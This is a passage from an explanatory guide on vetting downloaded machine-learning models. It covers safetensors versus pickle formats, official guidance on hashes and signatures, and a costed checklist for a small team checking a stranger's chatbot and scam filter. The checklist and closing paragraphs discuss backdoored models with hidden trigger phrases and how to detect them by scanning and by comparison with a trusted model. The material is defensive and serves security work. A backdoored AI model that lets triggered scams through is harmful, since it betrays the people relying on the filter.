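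Safe formats are more common, but estimates of their share differ. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 6.6% of Hugging Face models released with weights used safetensors. Zhao and colleagues found pickle or similar formats in just over 55% of the models they examined in 2024, which suggests a larger share for safer formats, though not necessarily for safetensors. The studies probably count repositories differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for today.

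Old formats also persist when people build on each other's models. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 fine-tuned versions of a popular sentiment classifier, which the scanner had flagged for its pickle file, and found that only four had moved to safetensors.

### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies recommend many of the same checks. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries advised organisations to inspect imported pretrained models in a secure, separate environment before fine-tuning them. Joint guidance on AI data from May 2025 adds that organisations should track where data comes from, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. NIST's taxonomy of attacks recommends that providers of web data publish hashes for users to check. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry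 group, approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

Much of this advice assumes an organisation with security staff, but small teams can follow a simpler version. To create a secure environment, they can load the model in a *container*, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, and give the container no access to passwords or the internet.

### The checks in order of cost

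The bicycle team could run the checks from quickest to slowest and stop as soon as one gives a good reason to reject a file. The times are rough estimates.

1. **Origin, ten minutes.** The team follows the link from the company's website to its hub page and looks for an official model of about the right size. If there is one, they can use it instead of the stranger's compact version.
2. **Version and format, ten minutes.** They pin the model and the dataset to exact commits, accept only safetensors and refuse loading code. They save copies of everything, with hashes, and read the chatbot's template.
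3. **Hash or signature, fifteen minutes.** If the publisher offers a signature, or a hash on its own website, they verify it. For the stranger's model, there will probably be nothing to verify.
4. **Isolation, half an hour.** They set up a container and load the models there.
5. **Public messages, up to six hours.** They read all 2,000 messages and look for odd words or names that occur almost only in messages labelled "genuine".
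6. **Tests before fine-tuning, an afternoon.** They run a backdoor scanner on the chatbot and compare its replies with those of the original model.
7. **Tests after fine-tuning, a day or more.** They repeat the tests on the finished models, because some harmful behaviour appears only after fine-tuning. They also read at least 50 of the chatbot's replies, including some on subjects unrelated to bicycles.

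The most informative test of the scam filter after fine-tuning is to compare it with a second filter. The team fine-tunes an encoder from a publisher they trust on the same 2,500 messages, which takes little time at this size. They then run both filters on the 500 held-back messages and read those the filters classify differently. If each filter is 95% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 48 messages. The real number is probably lower, because both filters tend to misclassify the same difficult messages. A group of scams that share an odd phrase and get past only the stranger's model would be a strong warning.

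The 500 messages may not contain the trigger, so the team could also run both filters on every new message and have a person read the disagreements. A fraudster with a trigger for the stranger's model would then also have to get past the trusted model. But if the trusted model is about as accurate, the team has little reason to keep the stranger's.
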